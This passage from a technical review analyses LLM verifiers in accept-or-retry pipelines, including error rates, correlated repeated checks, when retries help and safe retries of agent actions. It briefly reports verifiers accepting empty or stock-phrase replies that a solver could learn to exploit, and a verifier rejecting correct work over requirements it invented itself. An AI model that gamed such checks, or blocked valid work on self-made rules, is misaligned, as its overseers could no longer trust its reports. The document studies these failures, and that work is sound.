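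Language models that judge solutions usually accept too many wrong answers. In a comparison by Cai's team that Gupta and Joshi summarize, a language model accepted 33.6 percent of wrong answers on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, while a matching rule accepted none. One exception is AceMath-7B-RM, a model trained to score mathematics, which accepted only 2.0 percent of wrong answers but rejected 39.2 percent of correct ones. Those wrong answers were created by artificial corruption, however, and may have been easier to spot than a solver's natural mistakes.

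Zhang, Niyato and colleagues (2026), in *An Agentic AI Framework with Large Language Models and Chain-of-Thought*, give complete counts for an accept-or-retry loop. Their solver turned a description of drone deliveries and computing tasks into equations, one part at a time. The solver and verifier both used GPT-5.6 Luna at its low reasoning setting, with separate instructions and memories. Over six runs, the verifier judged 73 responses:

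| | Verifier accepts | Verifier rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid responses | 35 | 4 | 39 |
| Invalid responses | 1 | 33 | 34 |

The verifier accepted 35 of 39 correct formulations (a = 0.90) and 1 of 34 incorrect ones (f = 0.03). It rejected the other four correct formulations because of requirements it had added itself, such as an extra variable to make the equations linear when nobody had asked for linear equations. The incorrect formulation it accepted let a task count as finished before the task had received the computing time it needed.

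These rates are very good, but the sample is small. Even if the 34 invalid responses were independent, a 95 percent confidence interval for f would extend to about 15 percent. They weren't fully independent, because all six runs used the same problem and some responses were second or third attempts at the same part. The narrow questions also helped the verifier. Its overall accuracy was 93.2 percent here, but could fall below 84.6 percent when the researchers divided the problem into fewer, broader parts.

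The next table compares the measured rates. Its last two columns show how each verifier would affect the results of a solver that is right 70 percent of the time, if the rates stayed the same.

| Verifier | a | f | Answers accepted | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching rule with a key, MATH-500 | 0.90 | 0.00 | 63% | 100% |
| Language model, MATH-500 | 0.84 | 0.34 | 69% | 85% |
| AceMath-7B-RM, corrupted answers | 0.61 | 0.02 | 43% | 99% |
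| GPT-5.6 Luna, logistics equations | 0.90 | 0.03 | 64% | 99% |

AceMath-7B-RM and GPT-5.6 Luna would reach the same precision, but AceMath-7B-RM would send back many more correct answers.

The rates would probably change with a different solver, so a team that upgrades its solver has to measure its verifier again. Gupta and Joshi cite a study of a verifier that worked without an answer key. In that study, f rose from 0.32 to 0.83 as the solver became stronger, because better solvers make fewer obvious mistakes. The true-accept rate also depended on difficulty. The verifier rejected 0.6 percent of correct answers to the easiest quarter of the problems and 49 percent of those to the hardest quarter.

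Some models also accept replies that contain no solution. Gupta and Joshi's review also reports that Zhao's team tested replies consisting of a single symbol or a stock opening phrase. On average, Llama-3-70B accepted 80.6 percent of them and GPT-4o accepted 14.6 percent. A solver can learn to exploit this weakness during training. This doesn't happen in a fixed pipeline, where the solver is not being trained, but the solver can still return an empty or interrupted reply. A format rule can stop such replies before they reach the verifier.

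### Language models that run their own tests

A model can also gather its own evidence. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-as-a-Verifier*, built a verifier from six model roles. One role lists the claims in a solution. Another turns the claims into conditions to check, but writes the conditions for the final result from the task description, without access to the solver's work. A third looks for gaps in the conditions, and the other three propose, run and review the checks. Ordinary code then combines the results into a verdict, ranging from "verified" down to "refuted". A solution can't be rated "verified" if a necessary check can't run.

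Sun and colleagues tested the system on 89 command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.1, with five recorded attempts at each. Only the 36 tasks with both successful and failed attempts tested the verifier's ability to choose between them. The verifier ranked a successful attempt first on 30 of these tasks. A verifier that used the same model but only read the record of each attempt did so on 24.

The scoring may have favoured the new system, because a task counted as a success if any top-ranked attempt had passed, and a short list of verdicts produces more ties for the top rank than a numerical score does. But the numerical scores carried little information. Of the 180 for these tasks, 139 lay between 0.45 and 0.55, which would also make it hard to choose a threshold.

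The six failures show what such a verifier can miss:

- On two tasks, it approved a failed attempt because its checks relied on files that the solver had left behind.
- On two others, it read one clause of the task too literally and rejected the only successful attempt.
- On the last two, it couldn't run the decisive check. One of these needed an image-recognition model that was not available.

Sometimes the verifier was right and the official tests were wrong. One task asked for a fast program to find the largest eigenvalue of a matrix and its eigenvector. The solver's program used a shortcut for 2 × 2 matrices that fails when the entries differ enormously in size. The official tests checked only one random matrix of each size, so the program passed. The verifier tried 4,083 arrays and found one for which the program violated the task's stated condition. Scoring the verifier against the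 official tests counts this correct rejection as a mistake, so the measured values of a and f include errors in the tests.

Sun and colleagues also let an agent use the verifier while it worked. With the verifier, the agent solved 73 of 87 Terminal-Bench tasks, up from 63, and 11 of 12 FrontierMath problems, up from 8, but the runs took roughly ten times as long. The agent received counterexamples and further chances to correct its work, so better judgment accounts for only part of the improvement.

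Running code may also help verifiers on mathematics. *AgentV-RL* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) trained a small verifier to follow a solution's steps from the problem to the answer, then work back from the answer to see whether it meets every condition. The verifier can run Python in both directions. When choosing among 128 solutions to each MATH-500 problem, it picked a correct answer 79.0 percent of the time, compared with 72.4 percent for a reasoning model of the same size that only read the solutions. The verifier had also received extra training, so the test does not isolate the effect of running code. On the easier GSM8K problems, the verifier scored 93.3 percent, below the 95.4 percent of a model that scores each step without running code.

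A model can also write the test program before any solution exists. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) studied this approach on four benchmarks that already had official tests. The study measured how well the generated tests' verdicts agreed with the official ones using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, and counted a missing verdict as wrong. On customer-service tasks, seven general-purpose coding tools running GLM-5.2 produced test programs that scored between 0.16 and 0.73. The Veritas system, which uses the same model but gives it instructions on what evidence will be available and how to write fair checks, scored 0.79.

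The verifier programs were mostly too strict. On Terminal-Bench, those from Veritas accepted only 45 percent of the reference solutions, which the official tests had confirmed as correct, so a gate using such a verifier would send back most correct solutions. Knowing more of the rules made this worse unless the model also had guidance on how to apply them. Without that guidance, the model wrote more checks and rejected more correct work, and the customer-service score fell from 0.79 to 0.25.

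### Verifier gain

Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, asked which pairings of solver and verifier work best. They used 37 open models from seven families, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The nine benchmarks included school and competition mathematics, Sudoku, logic puzzles and factual questions. Each verifier received the problem and the solver's response, reasoned in writing, and returned "correct" or "incorrect". The study compared three settings:

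- **Self-verification:** a model checks its own solutions.
- **Same-family verification:** a model checks solutions from other models in its family, such as a large Llama 3 model checking a small one.
- **Cross-family verification:** a model checks solutions from other families.

Their main measure, verifier gain, is the verifier's precision minus the solver's accuracy. In the 1,000-problem example, it is 0.875 − 0.70 = 0.175. The measure describes rejection sampling, in which the solver keeps writing new answers until the verifier accepts one. If every problem is equally hard and attempts are unlimited, accuracy rises to the verifier's precision, which in this example means from 70% to 87.5%.

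Real problems differ in difficulty, which usually makes the improvement smaller. Suppose the solver always succeeds on 70 percent of the problems and always fails on the rest. The verifier gain is still 0.175, but retrying never fixes a wrong answer, so accuracy stays at 70 percent. If a and f are the same for every problem and a is larger than f, the gain is an upper limit on the improvement.

Lu and colleagues compared verifier gain with the improvement from actual rejection sampling. They tested all 144 solver-verifier combinations of 12 of the smaller models. The solver had up to ten attempts at each problem, and if the verifier rejected them all, the last one counted. Pairs with a higher verifier gain improved more. The correlation was much stronger with ten attempts than with three, so verifier gain is probably a weaker guide to what a single retry will achieve.

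Self-verification produced the smallest gains and cross-family verification the largest. Better solvers were also more accurate verifiers overall, but they were more likely than weaker solvers to accept wrong answers from themselves or their own family, and slightly less likely to accept wrong answers from other families. The strongest families, Qwen3 and DeepSeek, gained almost nothing from checking their own work.

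One likely reason is that these models already check their work while solving. Lu and colleagues found phrases such as "let me check" and "wait" in 96 percent of Qwen3's solutions and 73 percent of DeepSeek's, but in only 1 to 2 percent of those from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. If an error remains in a Qwen3 solution, Qwen3 has usually checked the work once and missed it, so a second check is likely to miss it too. The evidence is indirect, because a model can write "wait" without checking anything, and it covers only four model families.

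Part of the pattern also arises because a strong solver leaves little room for improvement. With a = 0.90 and f = 0.30, verifier gain is 0.26 for a solver that is right 30 percent of the time, but only 0.03 for one that is right 95 percent of the time. When a Qwen3 model checks other families, it often checks weaker solvers, so a larger gain does not by itself show better judgment. The false-accept rates are better evidence of bias, although weaker solvers may also make more obvious mistakes.

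Gains were also larger on Sudoku, logic puzzles and mathematics than on factual questions. Checking a completed Sudoku is much easier than solving one, because the verifier only needs to look for repeated digits. But to check a fact, the verifier usually needs the same knowledge as the solver.

### Shared blind spots

A shared blind spot is a type of error that the solver tends to make and the verifier tends to accept. Lu and colleagues looked for shared blind spots by measuring how similar different models' solutions were. Verifiers accepted more of the solver's wrong answers when their own solutions were more similar to the solver's. Among verifiers from other model families, greater similarity also came with a clearly smaller gain.

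The verifier's only mistaken acceptance in the logistics experiment is a possible example. It accepted an error about the timing of computing work, and GPT-5.6 Luna made the same error when it wrote the equations without a planner or verifier. The model was apparently prone both to making this error and to accepting it.

According to *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (Han, 2026), *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) found that 14 open models missed an average of 64.5 percent of their own errors when checking themselves, but caught the same errors when they came from outside. A different model may therefore help as the verifier even if it is no better at mathematics.

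Using a model from a different family does not remove the problem, though. Han also cites a study by Kohli in which nine leading models from seven families, used as judges, together provided only about as much information as two independent votes.

The benefit of repeated checks depends on whether the verifier misses the same errors each time, which Tsui's average does not measure. Suppose a solver is right 70 percent of the time and the verifier accepts every correct answer. If each check independently has a 64.5 percent chance of missing any given error, 95 percent of the answers that pass five checks are correct. If the verifier always misses the same 64.5 percent of errors and catches the rest, 78 percent of accepted answers are correct after one check, and further checks do not raise that figure.

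### Why repeated checks add less and less

Han developed a theory for cases between these extremes. It concerns a system that returns an answer only if k checks in a row accept it. Earlier work by Aksu had assumed that the checks fail independently. Each check then multiplies the odds of a correct answer by a/f, so the odds after k checks are:

- p/(1 − p) × (a/f)ᵏ

Han instead gives each wrong answer its own chance α of passing a check. An obvious mistake might have α = 0.05 and a subtle one α = 0.95. The false-accept rate f is the average of α over all the solver's wrong answers. The chance that a given wrong answer passes k checks is αᵏ, so the share of all wrong answers that pass is the average of αᵏ, written mₖ. If every correct answer passes, the precision after k checks is:

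- rₖ = p / (p + (1 − p)mₖ)

Unless α is the same for every wrong answer, mₖ is larger than fᵏ for any k above 1. The first check removes most of the obvious mistakes, so the wrong answers that reach the second are harder to catch. Among wrong answers that have passed k checks, the share that passes the next is mₖ₊₁/mₖ, which rises with every check.

In Han's main example, half of the answers are correct, f is 0.30, and the correlation between two verdicts on the same wrong answer is 0.30. The table tracks 1,000 wrong answers and 1,000 correct ones. The second column gives the share of the remaining wrong answers that each check accepts under Han's model.

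| Check | Accepts, of the wrong answers left | Wrong answers left, correlated | Wrong answers left, independent | Precision, correlated | Precision, independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 300 | 300 | 76.9% | 76.9% |
| 2 | 51% | 153 | 90 | 86.7% | 91.7% |
| 3 | 62% | 95 | 27 | 91.3% | 97.4% |
| 4 | 69% | 66 | 8 | 93.8% | 99.2% |
| 5 | 74% | 49 | 2 | 95.3% | 99.8% |

If the checks were independent, precision (which Han calls reliability) would be 99.8 percent after five checks, but the correlated model gives 95.3 percent. The share of returned answers that are wrong is therefore about 20 times as high as the independent calculation suggests. These figures come from a mathematical model, and Han tested the method only on synthetic data. Tsui's 64.5 percent comes from real models, but it does not show whether Han's assumed correlation of 0.30 is realistic.

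If a verifier accepts some wrong answers every time it checks them, repeating the check cannot raise precision (the share of accepted answers that are correct) above a fixed limit. That limit is p / (p + (1 − p)u), where p is the share of all answers that are correct and u is the share of wrong answers the verifier always accepts. With p = 0.50 and u = 0.10, the limit is 91 percent.

### Measuring the correlation with two verdicts

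A developer can estimate the correlation by running the verifier twice on each of a set of known wrong answers. These must come from the pipeline's own solver, since a verifier may easily catch another model's errors. Let m₁ be the share of verdicts that accept and m₂ the share of wrong answers that pass both times. The correlation is:

- ρ = (m₂ − m₁²) / (m₁(1 − m₁))

In the example above, 30 percent of the wrong answers pass a single check and 15.3 percent pass both. If the checks were independent, only 9 percent would pass both. The formula gives a correlation of (0.153 − 0.09) / 0.21 = 0.30. Han tried this on 4,000 simulated answers with a true correlation of 0.30 and got an estimate of 0.27 from two verdicts per answer.

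Another check by the same verifier is useful if the correlation is low and the check is worth the extra compute. If the correlation is high, the system needs different evidence, such as a program test or a check by a model from another family.

Two verdicts per answer are not enough to determine the highest precision a verifier can reach with repeated checks. Han simulated one verifier that always accepted a tenth of the wrong answers and another that accepted the same tenth 97 percent of the time. The first can never exceed 91 percent precision, while the second can approach 100 percent with enough verdicts. The two were almost indistinguishable with five verdicts per answer but clearly different with 50.

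### When extra checks do harm

Contrary to the assumption so far, real verifiers reject some correct answers, and they are more likely to reject some than others. For example, a verifier may repeatedly reject a sound but unusual proof and readily accept a conventional one. Han therefore also gives each correct answer its own chance of passing. Another check then raises precision only if the remaining correct answers are more likely to pass it than the remaining wrong ones.

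In Han's example, half of the answers are correct, a is 0.67 and f is 0.30. A single check clearly helps, since a is more than twice f. But few correct answers are almost certain to pass, while some wrong ones nearly always do. After many checks, the wrong answers begin to outlast the correct ones:

| Checks | Precision, correlated | Precision, independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69.0% | 69.0% |
| 3 | 77.6% | 91.7% |
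| 5 | 78.7% | 98.2% |
| 10 | 75.1% | 99.97% |
| 20 | 62.3% | almost 100% |

Han suggests that this effect has already appeared in practice, citing Huang and colleagues' finding that self-correction lowered accuracy. But the model in that study rewrote its answers after each review, so its accuracy could fall because it changed correct answers to wrong ones. Han's calculation shows that repeated checks can lower precision even when the answers stay the same.

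Requiring several acceptances also reduces coverage long before it reduces precision. In this example, precision rises from 69.0 percent to a peak of 78.7 percent with five checks, but only about 18 percent of the correct answers pass all five. A system that abstains after any rejection would withhold the rest.

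## What a single retry does to the error rate

A retry lets the system try again on problems where it would otherwise withhold an answer. In the example of 1,000 problems (p = 0.70, a = 0.90, f = 0.30), the gate rejects 280 answers, of which 210 are wrong and 70 correct. If the system always returns the second answer, the final accuracy depends on how many of those 280 problems it gets right on the retry.

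The system returns a correct answer in three cases:

- The first answer was correct and the gate accepted it: pa
- The first answer was correct, the gate rejected it, and the retry was correct too: p(1 − a)(1 − d)
- The first answer was wrong, the gate rejected it, and the retry repaired it: (1 − p)(1 − f)r

Adding these together gives:

- accuracy = p + (1 − p)(1 − f)r − p(1 − a)d

The middle term is the gain from repairs and the last term is the loss from damage. A retry cannot fix the 90 wrong answers that the gate accepted.

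In the simplest case, the retry is independent of the first attempt and equally likely to succeed. Then r = p and d = 1 − p, and the gain reduces to p(1 − p)(a − f). If a = f, the gain is zero because the gate rejects answers at random. For a given verifier, the gain is largest when the solver is right half the time.

A revision of the rejected answer usually behaves differently from an independent attempt, since the solver may repeat its mistake or keep a correct answer. The table compares an independent attempt with a revision that has r = 0.30 and d = 0.15, using the same verifier for both.

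| Solver accuracy | Retry | Repaired, per 1,000 | Damaged, per 1,000 | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | Independent | 147 | 21 | 82.6% |
| 70% | Revision | 63 | 10.5 | 75.3% |
| 95% | Independent | 33 | 5 | 97.9% |
| 95% | Revision | 10.5 | 14 | 94.6% |

The revision that adds five points to the weaker solver's accuracy slightly lowers the stronger solver's. Only 50 of the stronger solver's 1,000 answers are wrong, and the gate rejects 35 of them, along with 95 of the 950 correct answers. Because more correct answers than wrong ones are sent for revision, accuracy falls even when revision is twice as likely to fix a wrong answer as to spoil a correct one.

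### The break-even condition

A retry raises accuracy only if (1 − p)(1 − f)r is larger than p(1 − a)d. Hegde (2026), in *Detection Is Not Enough*, puts the same condition in a form that is easier to use. The share of rejected answers that are really wrong must exceed:

- d / (r + d)

A retry lowers the error rate only if wrong answers make up more than d/(r + d) of the rejections, where r is the chance that a retry corrects a wrong answer and d is the chance that it spoils a right one. With r = 0.30 and d = 0.15, this threshold is one third. Wrong answers make up 75 percent of the rejections for the 70 percent solver, but only 27 percent for the 95 percent solver. If r, d and the verifier's error rates stay the same, a retry raises the error rate for any solver that is right more than 93.3 percent of the time. In practice, a better solver would probably also be better at repairs.

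Hegde measured these quantities on GSM8K with LLaMA-2-7B-chat, a 2023 model that solved 27.8 percent of the 1,319 test questions on its first attempt. The verifier was a statistical classifier that used features such as false equations and unused numbers. It rejected 540 answers, of which 473 were wrong. The retry repaired 58 of the wrong answers (r = 0.12) and damaged 50 of the 67 correct ones (d = 0.75). At these rates, at least 85.9 percent of the rejected answers must be wrong for the retry to break even. In this test 87.6 percent were wrong, so the 540 retries produced a net gain of eight correct answers, which could easily be chance.

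A perfect verifier wouldn't have changed the result much. Hegde estimates that spending the 540 retries only on wrong answers would have gained 66 questions, or 5 percentage points, if the repair rate stayed the same. Doubling the repair rate with the existing verifier would have gained as many. The damage rate of 75 percent is close to the model's usual error rate of 72 percent, so the retry worked much like a fresh attempt. A stronger model would have different repair and damage rates, but the break-even formula would still apply.

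Anchan and Sen use a simpler formula for one retry. If the solver's error rate is e, the verifier catches a share q of the errors, and the retry fails with probability eᵣ, the final error rate is:

- e(1 − q) + e·q·eᵣ

Here e is 1 − p, q is 1 − f, and eᵣ is 1 − r. The formula has no damage term because it assumes that checking never turns a correct output into a wrong one, which in an accept-or-retry loop means that the verifier never rejects a correct answer. For the independent retry, the formula gives 84.7 percent instead of 82.6. For the strong solver with the revision, it gives about 96 percent instead of 94.6, so it predicts an improvement where there is a loss. Because the formula can never predict a loss, it is safe to use only when the verifier rejects almost no correct work.

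### Easy and hard problems

The 82.6 percent figure also assumes that every problem is equally hard. Suppose instead that the solver is right 95 percent of the time on half the problems and 45 percent of the time on the other half. Its average is still 70 percent, and the first check still accepts and rejects the same numbers of right and wrong answers. But most of the rejected wrong answers now come from the harder half, so a retry corrects 49 percent of all rejected wrong answers instead of 70 percent, and final accuracy is 78.9 percent.

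In general, if a and f are the same for every problem, the gain from a fresh attempt is:

- (a − f) × [p(1 − p) − V]

V is the variance of the solver's chance of success across problems, which is 0.0625 in the example. For a solver that always succeeds on some problems and always fails on the others, V equals p(1 − p) and the gain is zero. Average accuracy alone is therefore not enough to predict the effect of a retry. A developer can estimate V by running the solver several times on each test problem.

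### What to return after a second rejection

If the gate also checks the second answer, the system needs a fallback rule for problems where the gate rejects both. If the problems are equally hard and the attempts are independent, the gate accepts 72 percent of the second answers, which leaves 78 of the 1,000 problems without an accepted answer.

| Fallback rule | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
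| Return the last answer | 82.6% | 17.4% | 0% |
| Return the best-scored answer, if the scores always pick correctly | 84.1% | 15.9% | 0% |
| Abstain | 80.6% | 11.5% | 7.8% |

Abstaining withholds about 20 correct answers and 59 wrong ones, so it is the better rule whenever the penalty for a wrong answer is more than about a third of the credit for a correct one. Choosing the higher-scored answer can add at most 1.5 points here, because both answers are wrong on most of these problems.

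With abstention, a retry raises coverage from 72 to 92 percent, but the share of returned answers that are correct stays at 87.5 percent. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026) proves that this share stays the same for any number of independent attempts. If each attempt has probability s of being accepted and probability b of being both wrong and accepted, the wrong share of accepted answers is b/s, which in this example is 0.09 / 0.72, or 12.5 percent.

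With the mix of easy and hard problems, precision falls slightly. Only about 80 percent of the answers accepted on the second attempt are correct, because problems that reach a second attempt are more likely to be hard. A system that reports its confidence should therefore report lower confidence in these answers.

These calculations also assume that the verifier judges the second answer independently of the first, but evidence on verifier programs written by language models suggests otherwise. *VerifierBench* (2026) found that 88 to 96 percent of false rejections came from verifiers that rejected every answer to their task, right or wrong. A retry cannot help in these cases, because the verifier will reject the second answer too. If verifiers like these on a tenth of the tasks caused all the false rejections in the example, the system would abstain on 13.6 percent of problems instead of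 7.8 and get 75.6 percent right instead of 80.6.

A language model may also judge the second answer more leniently than the first. *Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency* (2026) reports that verifiers become more lenient when their context includes earlier auditing and repair. This leniency would raise both a and f on the second check. Giving the verifier a new context for each answer is a simple precaution.

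### Keeping the first answer unless the second passes

After a revision, the system can also keep the first answer unless the gate accepts the second. A repair then counts only if the gate accepts it, and damage occurs only if the gate accepts the wrong replacement. If the gate's rates are the same on the second answer, accuracy becomes:

- p + (1 − p)(1 − f)ra − p(1 − a)df

The gate keeps 90 percent of the repairs and 30 percent of the damage. It matters more when the solver is more accurate. For the 70 percent solver, it barely changes accuracy after the retry (75.4 instead of 75.3 percent). For the 95 percent solver, it raises accuracy after the retry from 94.6 to 95.5 percent, so retrying is now better than keeping the first answer.

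Xia (2026), in *Guarded Repair for Harm-Aware Post-hoc Replacement of LLM Mathematical Reasoning*, tested a strict version of the rule on all 1,319 GSM8K test problems. DeepSeek-v4-flash gave the first answers and got 95.60 percent right. The GuardedRepair system then runs simple checks on each solution, such as whether the equations hold and whether the solution uses all the numbers. If these raise a warning, the larger DeepSeek-v4-pro writes up to three repairs. A repair replaces the old answer only if it passes a fixed set of rules, including one that requires explicit arithmetic leading to the new answer.

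| Method | Accuracy | Wrong answers fixed | Correct answers broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answers only | 95.60% | 0 | 0 |
| Solve every problem again with the larger model | 93.03% | 13 | 47 |
| Solve only the flagged problems again | 96.06% | 13 | 7 |
| Three fresh solutions to each flagged problem, with the same rules | 96.29% | 12 | 3 |
| GuardedRepair | 96.89% | 17 | 0 |

Only 58 of the 1,319 solutions were wrong, but the checks flagged 508, so at least 450 of the flagged solutions were correct. A system that always returned the retry would therefore reduce errors only if its damage rate were less than about an eighth of its repair rate. GuardedRepair can still work with a poor trigger because it makes the original solution hard to replace.

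The strict rules also rejected some good repairs. The larger model produced at least one correct repair for 25 of the 58 wrong answers, but the system accepted only 17. When Xia removed the rule about explicit arithmetic, the system fixed 15 answers and broke two. Three further runs from the same first answers all improved accuracy but broke a few correct answers, so the zero in the table is partly due to luck.

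### A fresh attempt or a revision

GuardedRepair did better when the larger model saw the old solution and the warning than when it started afresh, but neither approach was clearly better in a direct comparison on programming tasks. Rykhtik (2026), in *Verification-Gated Redraw and Repair for Local Small Language Models*, tested a gate with a single retry on 72 tasks in Python, SQL and shell scripting. If the first program failed its public tests, the system separately tried a redraw, which gave the model only the original task, and a repair, which also gave it the rejected program and the test's error message. Rykhtik then scored the final program on hidden tests.

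| Model | First answer | Redraw | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ornith 1.5 9B | 37 of 72 | 43 | 38 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 40 of 72 | 45 | 46 |

None of the differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The public tests rejected no correct programs, so neither kind of retry could replace a correct program with an incorrect one. For Ornith, the redraw fixed 6 of 18 rejected programs and the repair fixed 1. For Gemma, the redraw fixed 5 of 23 and the repair fixed 6.

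False acceptances were a larger obstacle. The public tests accepted 17 of Ornith's 35 wrong first programs and 9 of Gemma's 32. Even a retry that always succeeded would have left Ornith at 76.4 percent accuracy and Gemma at 87.5 percent. Sixteen of the 40 Python tasks had no runnable public examples, so for those the gate checked little more than whether the program loaded and contained the required function.

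Whether a revision has an advantage depends on how much of the rejected answer is worth keeping. Only 33 percent of the wrong solutions in Hegde's experiment contained a false equation, and in about half of those, the first equation was already false. So at most 16 percent had a correct beginning that a revision could build on. For the rest, the model had to start over, often because it had misread the question and then calculated correctly. Telling the model what kind of mistake it had made still helped a little. On the training questions, it repaired 18.5 percent of wrong answers with the diagnosis and 15.1 percent without it.

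The verifier also affects revision by choosing which answers the solver must redo. *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026) compared reviewers on 100 problems. Accuracy was 52 percent without a review, 52 percent with a weak reviewer, 58 percent when the model reviewed itself, and 64 percent with a reviewer from another model family. Only the 12-point gain with the reviewer from another family was statistically significant. As the title indicates, better reviewers helped by choosing more accurately which answers to reject, not by improving the solver's repairs.

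That study also separates two outcomes that r and d leave out. A retry can return the same answer or replace one wrong answer with another. Both use up a retry without changing accuracy. If most retries return the same answer, the developer should consider a redraw or a higher temperature. If most produce new wrong answers, the problem may be too hard for the solver or the plan may be wrong.

### Going back to the plan

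A retry, whether a redraw or a revision, cannot fix a mistake made before the point where it starts. As in the cookie problem, it has to restart from the stage where the mistake occurred, which may be the hypothesis stage or the planner.

STAR-PólyaMath, the mathematics system by Wu and colleagues, retries at three levels. After a challenge, the Reasoner defends or revises the current step. A trace-back returns to an earlier numbered step and discards the work that followed, except for results already verified. A re-plan, which the Meta-Strategist must approve, abandons the whole approach and bars the system from trying the failed directions again.

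To test the two longer retries, the researchers turned every trace-back and re-plan into an ordinary challenge. They used GPT-5.2 for all roles and averaged four runs:

| Benchmark | Full system | Challenges only |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (30 problems with short answers) | 100.00 | 91.67 |
| Apex 2025 (12 very hard problems with short answers) | 52.08 | 16.67 |
| Putnam 2025 (12 proofs) | 91.67 | 37.50 |
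| IMO 2025 (6 proofs) | 75.00 | 17.86 |

The benchmarks are small, but the drops are too large and consistent to dismiss. Results worsened most on long proofs, probably because an early mistake can invalidate many later steps.

One Apex problem shows how local retries can get stuck. It asks for the largest constant in an inequality, and the correct value is 1/2. Under its first plan, STAR-PólyaMath settled on 3/4 and tried to prove it. Three attempts at a step timed out, and each time the system went back and tried again with the same target. The Meta-Strategist then concluded that the bound was false rather than hard to prove, and ordered a new plan that could not assume 3/4. With that plan, the system found 1/2. GPT-5.5 on its own had solved this problem in one of eight runs.

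STAR-PólyaMath also reduces the damage from false rejections by letting the Reasoner argue with the Verifier, whereas a solver in a simple loop has to produce something new even when the objection is mistaken. Without sustained argument between the two, the Putnam score fell from 91.67 to 75.00 and the IMO score from 75.00 to 41.67.

A pipeline can return to the planner without discarding its earlier results. *Verified Multi-Agent Orchestration* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes VMAO, a system for market research questions. A planner divides a question into subquestions, and a verifier scores how completely the results answer each one. The planning stage can then retry weak subquestions or add new ones, and it merges the new results with the old. In one example, the first round fully answered two of five subquestions. The system retried the other three and added two more, after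 which six of the seven were fully answered.

The loop ends when the system has answered 80 percent of the subquestions, or when its confidence is at least 75 percent and half the subquestions are complete. It also ends after three rounds, after a million tokens, or when a round improves the results by less than 5 percent. One of these last three limits ended the loop for over three quarters of the questions.

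On 25 questions, VMAO averaged 4.2 for completeness on a five-point scale, compared with 3.1 for a single agent, but used 8.5 times as many tokens. A fixed sequence of agents without verification scored 3.5 and used 3.5 times as many tokens as the single agent. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of replanning from that of verification or extra searching. Most replanning decisions were to retry an existing subquestion, so failed searches probably caused more gaps than bad plans did, and a plain retry is enough for gaps of that kind.

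### Retrying an action

The accuracy formula assumes that a rejected answer has no effect outside the system, which isn't true of a payment or an email. If a server sends a message but its confirmation gets lost, the agent gets a timeout and may send the message again. The timeout works like a false rejection, and no fallback rule can undo the duplicate message.

Kalappurackal Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, tested a safer kind of retry in a simulator. After an unclear result, the system checks whether the action has already taken effect. It retries only if the check shows that it hasn't, and at most once. Each request also carries an idempotency key, an identifier that lets the server recognise and ignore a repeated request.

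In one task, an agent had to create a customer record, activate it and send exactly one welcome message. At the highest rate of simulated faults, the agent that retried without checking caused duplicate effects in 72 percent of runs, compared with 20 percent for the safer version. Task success rose from 64 to 100 percent.

A separate comparison suggests that the check matters more than the retry. An agent that checked but never retried succeeded in about 80 percent of runs and caused duplicates in 20 percent. With the retry, it succeeded in 72 percent and caused duplicates in 28 percent. The test had too few runs to show that the retry did harm, but it gives no reason to retry actions automatically. Updates can also take time to appear, so a check made too early may report that a successful action failed. The researchers therefore allow a third verdict, "unknown", which doesn't trigger a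 retry.

### Why one retry and not many

In theory, more retries usually help. With independent attempts and equally hard problems, a gated loop approaches 87.5 percent accuracy, a verifier gain of 17.5 points. One retry gives 12.6 of those points, two give 16.1, and three give 17.1. With the revision (r = 0.30, d = 0.15), accuracy is 75.3 percent after one retry, 78.4 after two, and 80.0 after three. Even the strong solver, which falls to 94.6 percent after one revision, would recover to 95.3 after a second, because the verifier rejects some of the answers that the first revision broke.

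These figures assume the rates stay constant, but the problems that remain after each round are harder than the earlier ones. On a problem the solver can't solve, extra attempts only give the verifier more chances to accept a wrong answer. If the verifier accepts 30 percent of wrong answers and judges each attempt independently, the chance that it has accepted one is 51 percent after two attempts and 83 percent after five. Limiting retries prevents many of these errors when the system can abstain.

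Revision is worse without a working gate. If the system revises every answer, right or wrong, accuracy moves towards r / (r + d), whatever its starting value. In the example, that value is 66.7 percent, below the solver's original 70 percent.

Wu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?*, use this limit to decide when to stop. Their method, VRR-Stop, describes a loop with four probabilities, which are the false-accept rate, the false-reject rate (1 − a), the repair rate and the damage rate. It works as follows:

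1. Ask the verifier for eight separate accept-or-reject votes on the current answer.
2. Use the votes and the verifier's error rates to calculate the probability that the answer is correct.
3. If the probability is below r / (r + d), repair the answer and start again. Otherwise, return it.

The third step applies the break-even condition to a single answer. VRR-Stop estimates the verifier's error rates from repeated votes, without an answer key, but it needs up to 300 labelled examples to estimate r and d.

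The main test used Qwen2.5-3B on 500 GSM8K problems. To make repair risky, the researchers changed a number or condition in the repairer's copy of the problem, while the verifier saw the original. In one case, the solver correctly answered 75 dollars but got only four of eight votes. Because its copy said "17 minutes" instead of "10 minutes", the repairer changed the answer to 40 dollars, which then got six votes.

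| Policy | Accuracy | Average repairs |
|---|---|---|
| No repair | 70.0% | 0 |
| One forced repair | 24.6% | 1 |
| Five forced repairs | 11.6% | 5 |
| Repair until most votes accept | 69.0% | 0.92 |
| VRR-Stop | 72.2% | 0.72 |

Repair fixed 32 percent of wrong answers and broke 79 percent of correct ones, so it is worthwhile only when an answer has less than a 29 percent chance of being correct. The measured rates imply that chance is 27 percent for a first answer with four votes and 75 percent for one with five, so VRR-Stop should repair the four-vote answer and return the five-vote one. Its 60.6-point lead over five forced repairs is mainly due to the harm those repairs did. Its 2.2-point lead over making no repairs could be chance.

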